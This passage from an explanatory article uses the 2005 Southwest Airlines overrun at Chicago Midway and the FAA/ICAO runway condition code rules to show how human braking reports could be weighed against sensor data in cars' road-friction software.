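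## Pilots' reports of slippery runways

Aviation has the most developed rules for using human reports of a slippery surface. After landing on a snowy runway, a pilot tells air traffic control how well the aircraft braked, and controllers pass the report to the next crew. Airport staff also inspect the runway. The next crew uses this information to calculate its landing distance and decide whether the runway is long enough.

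### The overrun at Chicago Midway

On the evening of 8 December 2005, Southwest Airlines flight 1248, a Boeing 737, ran off the end of a snowy runway at Chicago Midway. It went through two fences onto a public road and hit a car, killing a child inside.

According to NTSB's *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), a controller told the crew about nine minutes before touchdown that braking was fair except at the end of the runway, where it was poor. Three minutes before touchdown, another report described braking as good on the first half of the runway and poor on the second. A controller failed to pass on a third report, in which the pilot of a smaller aircraft called the braking poor, though NTSB doubts that hearing it would have changed the crew's decision.

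Southwest's manual told pilots to use the worse term when a report was mixed. It also prohibited landing with "poor" braking and a tailwind above 5 knots. The tailwind was 8 knots, so the two rules together required the crew to divert to another airport. The pilots knew the tailwind limit but not the rule on mixed reports. They had agreed to divert if braking was poor along the whole runway, so they continued.

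Three earlier Southwest crews had landed in similar winds after receiving reports that included "poor". The NTSB thinks these landings probably influenced the decision. It also suggests that those crews either didn't know the rule or didn't follow it.

The crew calculated their landing distance on a laptop that accepted only one braking term at a time, so the first officer ran the calculation once for "fair" and once for "poor". The usable runway was 5,826 feet (1,776 m) long, and the airline allowed a landing with any positive margin.

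| Braking term entered | Runway left, as displayed | Runway left, using Boeing's data and the 8-knot tailwind |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 560 feet | −260 feet |
| Poor | 40 feet | −2,070 feet |

A negative number means that the aircraft would stop beyond the end of the runway. Southwest had programmed the laptop with more optimistic performance data than Boeing recommended for braking worse than "good". For "poor" braking, the laptop also displayed the real tailwind of 8 knots but calculated with the permitted maximum of 5. With the real tailwind, even Southwest's data would have given −260 feet, and the number would have appeared in a red box.

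The pilots also believed that reverse thrust, which redirects the engines' exhaust forwards to slow the aircraft, would give them several hundred feet more than the laptop displayed. But the laptop had already included its effect.

Adding a 15% safety margin to the landing distance would have prevented the landing. The displayed margin for "fair" implies a landing distance of 5,266 feet. Adding 15% brings this to 6,056 feet, 230 feet more than was available. For "poor", the distance with 15% added would have been about 830 feet too long.

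The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's late use of reverse thrust. The crew were using automatic brakes for the first time, which distracted them. The thrust reversers did not fully deploy until about 18 seconds after touchdown, and the engines took about nine more seconds to reach high power. In simulations with maximum reverse thrust from two seconds after touchdown until the aircraft stopped, 271 feet of runway remained.

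The decision to land still mattered more than the probable cause suggests, because a crew could have used reverse thrust as Southwest taught and still have overrun the runway. Under the airline's normal procedure, pilots apply reverse thrust promptly but begin to reduce it at 80 knots. In another simulation, which used that procedure, the aircraft stopped 1,351 feet beyond the end of the runway.

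The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, require a landing-distance calculation before every arrival, with a margin of at least 15%. It wanted landing computers to display their critical assumptions and airlines to train pilots to interpret braking reports. It also asked the FAA for standards on how to make and interpret these reports and use them to estimate an aircraft's braking ability.

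The FAA had already tried to make the 15% margin compulsory in 2006, but issued voluntary guidance instead after the industry objected. In April 2007 a regional jet overran a snowy runway at Traverse City, Michigan. Its airline had adopted the margin, but the crew had not done the calculation.

### How accurate the reports were

Pilots' braking reports are subjective. According to the NTSB, they depend on the pilot's experience and expectations, the type of aircraft, and how the pilot slows it down. The FAA's *Airport Field Condition Assessments and Winter Operations Safety* (2016) warns that reports can vary significantly even for the same contaminated surface, and that each applies only to the part of the runway where the pilot braked.

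At Midway, however, the reports were fairly accurate. With Boeing's data, "fair" braking meant stopping 260 feet beyond the runway and "poor" braking meant 2,070 feet. Investigators used the flight recorder to work out how well the aircraft had actually braked, then simulated the landing with prompt reverse thrust. It stopped 531 feet beyond the end with Boeing's reverse-thrust procedure and 1,351 feet beyond it with Southwest's. Both results lie between Boeing's figures for "fair" and "poor", so the mixed reports gave a reasonable picture of the runway. (The comparison is rough, because the calculations may have assumed different touchdown points and amounts of reverse thrust.)

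The larger error came from converting the pilots' words into distances. For "poor" braking with the same tailwind, Southwest's and Boeing's data differed by 1,810 feet (about 550 m). The lane-keeping controller has the same weakness, because its lowest starting value for μ is too high for black ice.

The airport's friction-measuring equipment was less accurate than the pilots' reports. Its average reading was 0.67 about half an hour before the landing, just after staff had cleared the runway, and 0.40 a few minutes after the accident. Both readings counted as "good" in the conversion table used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which set the threshold at 0.40. But the flight data implied that the aircraft's braking ability was about a fifth of what it would have been on a bare, dry runway.

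Such equipment can be very inconsistent on snow. In Canadian data, readings on up to 3 mm of loose snow ranged from 0.16 to 0.76. Both Midway readings were within that range, so neither could show whether the runway was safe.

Midway therefore shows that an instrument should not always outweigh a person. The pilots had braked a large aircraft at landing speed, which was much closer to what the next crew would do than a test with a small measuring device. One accident cannot establish how reliable pilots are in general, and reports from pilots of much smaller aircraft might have been less useful.

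### Computing braking from a landing

An aircraft can also measure the runway as it lands. The calculation starts with the force that slows the aircraft, then subtracts the contributions of air resistance and reverse thrust. The remainder comes from the wheel brakes. The airplane braking coefficient is

braking coefficient = force from wheel braking / (weight − lift)

This differs slightly from μ because it also depends on the brakes and the antiskid system.

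Suppose an aircraft is slowing at 1.3 m/s², with air resistance and reverse thrust contributing 0.5 m/s². The wheels provide the other 0.8 m/s², so if lift is negligible, the coefficient is 0.8/9.81, or about 0.08. A pilot who landed on the same runway without reverse thrust and with negligible air resistance would feel only 0.8 m/s². The two pilots might describe the surface differently, but the calculation would give the same coefficient.

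As in a car, gentle braking shows only that at least that much grip is available. The NTSB suggested that pilots brake for several seconds below 60 knots so that the aircraft could obtain a useful estimate of grip. Software would then adjust the estimate for the next aircraft's type, weight and brakes. The NTSB expected this to produce better information than pilots' verbal reports, friction equipment or measurements of snow depth, without interrupting traffic.

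The idea dated from 1982, when NTSB asked FAA to study systems that calculated braking on board and displayed it in the cockpit. FAA objected in 1987 that such systems would encourage crews to use very slippery runways, and that values from one type of aircraft would be of little use to crews flying another. The first objection applies to cars too, since a driver who sees a precise friction value may drive closer to the limit of the tires' grip.

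By January 2007, Boeing, the FAA, Southwest and its pilots' association agreed that a system for computing braking had technical merit, but nobody had yet tested one on an airliner in service. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first demonstrate that such a system was feasible and, if it was, require airlines to use it. The reporting scheme that the FAA introduced in 2016 has categories for pilots' reports, friction readings and observations from airport vehicles, but still has none for computed braking.

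### Seven codes for a runway

After the Midway accident, the FAA set up a committee of regulators, airlines, airports and manufacturers. According to the FAA's *Airport Operator TALPA FAQs* (2016), the committee's main recommendations were that everyone involved use the same terms and that airports assess runways with a single table, the runway condition assessment matrix.

Airport staff record what is on each third of the runway, how deep it is, and in some cases the air temperature. The matrix converts this into a code from 0 to 6. A simplified version follows.

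| Code | Typical surface | Pilot's term for the braking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dry | None |
| 5 | Frost, a wet surface, or up to 3 mm of snow or slush | Good |
| 4 | Compacted snow at −15 °C or colder | Good to medium |
| 3 | More than 3 mm of snow, or compacted snow above −15 °C | Medium |
| 2 | More than 3 mm of water or slush | Medium to poor |
| 1 | Ice | Poor |
| 0 | Wet ice, or snow over ice | Nil |

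"Medium" replaced "fair" in October 2016. Pilots can apply the terms' definitions directly. Braking is "medium", for example, if the aircraft slows noticeably less than it should for the braking effort, or if steering is noticeably worse.

Aircraft manufacturers supply performance data for these surface types, so crews can use a code to find the landing distance for their aircraft. Airports report codes only when more than a quarter of the runway is contaminated, and crews who receive one need to check their landing or take-off performance.

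ICAO adopted the same approach internationally as the Global Reporting Format. It approved the rules for airports in May 2016, to start in November 2020, according to ICAO's *Global Reporting Format*. ICAO later postponed the start to 4 November 2021, according to its *Amendments to Annexes and PANS Relating to the Global Reporting Format*.

The airport is responsible for the code. According to the FAA, airlines may not change it, though their pilots' reports can lead the airport to do so. Pilots therefore provide evidence without setting the official value. A car lacks this separation if the driver's "it is dry" directly overwrites the friction estimate.

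### Lowering a code

The matrix lists pilots' reports among its "downgrade" criteria, as does ICAO's *Runway Condition Assessment Matrix (RCAM)*. If a pilot reports worse braking than the code implies, airport staff may lower the code. FAA's rules also let them lower it if a friction reading is low or their truck brakes or steers badly. The rules let staff decide how far to lower the code.

*Global Reporting Format Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from the airports' association ACI, gives the example of a runway that is slippery when wet. The runway's surface gives it a code of 3, which the airport lowers to 2 after reports from pilots.

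Applying the current matrix to Midway shows how much a pilot's report can matter. At about 18:50, some 25 minutes before the overrun, the airport described the runway as 90% covered by wet snow up to 1/16 inch (1.6 mm) deep. Snow that thin would give each third of the runway a code of 5 (5/5/5), which corresponds to "good" braking.

Then pilots report good braking on the first half and poor on the second. "Poor" corresponds to code 1. The last third lies entirely in the second half and the middle third partly in it, so cautious staff could change the codes to 5/1/1. A landing aircraft most needs its brakes on the poor section, because it is running out of runway, and an average of the three codes would hide the poor braking there.

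*Global Reporting Format (GRF)* (2024), an article in the aviation-safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, recommends that airports check the accuracy of their codes against pilots' reports. At Midway, this check would have revealed a problem that neither the recorded snow depth nor the friction equipment had shown.

### Raising a code

FAA makes it much harder to raise a code. The airport may do so only if the surface conditions give a code of 0 or 1, and may raise it no higher than 3. Under the 2016 rules, it needs all of the following:

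- A calibrated friction device must give a reading of at least 40, equivalent to 0.40, on each third whose code the airport wants to raise.
- All other observations, including how an airport vehicle brakes, must support the higher code.
- Staff must keep monitoring the runway for as long as the higher code applies.

Suppose ice gives each third of a runway a code of 1. After staff spread sand, the friction readings are 44, 42 and 37. Their truck brakes well everywhere, and the latest pilot reports medium braking along the whole runway. The airport may raise the first two codes to 3, but the last must stay at 1 because its friction reading is below 40, whatever the pilot reports.

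If the pilot had reported "good" braking but staff had taken no friction readings, all three codes would have stayed at 1. Staff would also have no basis for a higher code if the readings were all above 40 but a pilot reported poor braking, because the observations would disagree.

The Midway readings help explain the need for agreement. Just after the accident, the equipment measured 0.41, 0.40 and 0.38 on the three thirds of the runway. Two of those readings would meet today's threshold for raising a code, although an airliner had just failed to stop there.

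Oddly, an airport can raise an icy runway's code from 1 to 3 but cannot raise a slushy runway's code from 2 to 3. The FAA allows the exception for ice because the friction of ice varies a great deal. Friction devices are also unreliable in slush deeper than 3 mm, so they could not provide the necessary evidence. The airport has to clear the slush and assess the surface again.

ACI says that under the international scheme, pilots' observations can prompt an airport to either lower or raise a runway's code. Under FAA's rules, an airport needs other evidence besides a pilot's favourable report to raise a code. FAA's approach makes sense because a code that is too low may cause delays and diversions, while one that is too high may cause an overrun.

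The FAA's *Airport Field Condition Assessments and Winter Operations Safety* (2020) incorporates two sets of changes made after the 2016 rules, so some details of those rules may be out of date.

### When a report goes out of date

At Midway, an inch of snow had fallen in the hour before the landing. At that rate, if none melted or blew away, a layer 1/16 inch deep would pass the 1/8-inch (3 mm) limit for code 5 in under four minutes. The codes based on the surface alone would then be 3/3/3. The pilots' reports could lower these to 3/1/1, but their reports of "good" braking on the first half could not raise the code there back to 5.

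The FAA requires a new assessment whenever the surface changes, for example because of snowfall, ploughing, sand or chemicals. After ploughing or treatment, aircraft should not use the runway until staff have assessed it again. If contaminants remain but conditions are not changing, staff must still update the report at the start of each shift.

Pilots' reports can also trigger a reassessment. According to Technique Brief's *Runway Condition Assessments*, a guide for pilots, the FAA treats two "poor" reports in a row, after earlier reports of good or medium braking, as a sign that the runway is deteriorating and that staff should reassess it.

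Two such reports are much stronger evidence than one person repeating himself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the runway has become slippery, and that pilots report "poor" 60% of the time on a slippery runway and 5% of the time on a good one. (These rates are invented for illustration.) One "poor" report raises the chance to 57%, and a second raises it to 94% if the pilots' errors are independent. In practice the second pilot has probably heard the first report and may be influenced by it, but he has also tested the braking himself.

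After a single report of "nil" braking, the FAA considers it acceptable for the airport to close the runway before the next flight and keep it closed until staff are satisfied that the problem is gone. The electronic notice system doesn't accept a code of 0 and prompts the airport to close the runway.

Previously, the airport had to describe the surface accurately, and the pilot alone decided whether to use it. The FAA concluded that accident data did not support this arrangement. Once a pilot has reported nil braking, other pilots can no longer decide for themselves that the runway is usable, even though some of these reports will be exaggerated.

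### What would work in a car

A car could use the same terms as its driver. It could ask "Does the car slow down normally when you brake?", which the driver can test, rather than "Is it dry?", which he would judge by appearance. If he has not braked, the software should record that he has not tested the surface. Aviation's scale does not need such an entry because every landing involves slowing down.

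Carmakers also need to agree on a friction coefficient for each term. If one assumes μ = 0.3 for "poor" and another assumes 0.15, the same report will produce estimated stopping distances that differ by a factor of two. The software should use cautious values and display its assumptions, so that drivers don't count the same safety margin twice, as the Midway crew did with reverse thrust.

The FAA's restrictions on raising a runway condition code could apply to cars almost unchanged. A driver's report of a slippery road could slow the car at once, but a report of a dry road could help restore its speed only if a braking measurement and the other evidence agreed. The car would then have to keep checking. A driver who is right about a dry road would sometimes have to wait, but a braking test takes far less time than a runway inspection.

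A driver's report of the road surface should expire much sooner than a pilot's report of a runway, because a car at 80 km/h covers 1.3 km in a minute. A report of "dry" should expire when the car leaves the stretch of road described, when the temperature drops towards freezing, or when snow starts to fall. A report of ice on a particular bridge can usefully be kept longer, because another car may reach that bridge within minutes.

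Other parts of the system depend on conditions that roads lack. Pilots are trained and use defined terms, whereas drivers often misjudge slippery roads and have no common scale for describing them. A runway is also a single known surface that staff can inspect, treat and close. At Midway, five airliners had landed on the runway in the 25 minutes before the accident, but on a quiet country road at night, the last car may have passed an hour ago and left no report.

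Flight crews also have time to think. The crew at Midway had a written rule, enough fuel to reach another city and about nine minutes after the first mixed report, but they still misapplied the reports. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who sees a shiny patch 100 m ahead has 4.5 seconds before reaching it. That is too little time to count on the driver to look up a rule or compare two calculations, so the car's software has to apply the cautious interpretation automatically.

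The car's task is easier in one respect. An aircraft that has touched down too fast for the runway has few options left, but a car can usually start slowing as soon as it receives a worrying report and speed up again once it has better evidence.
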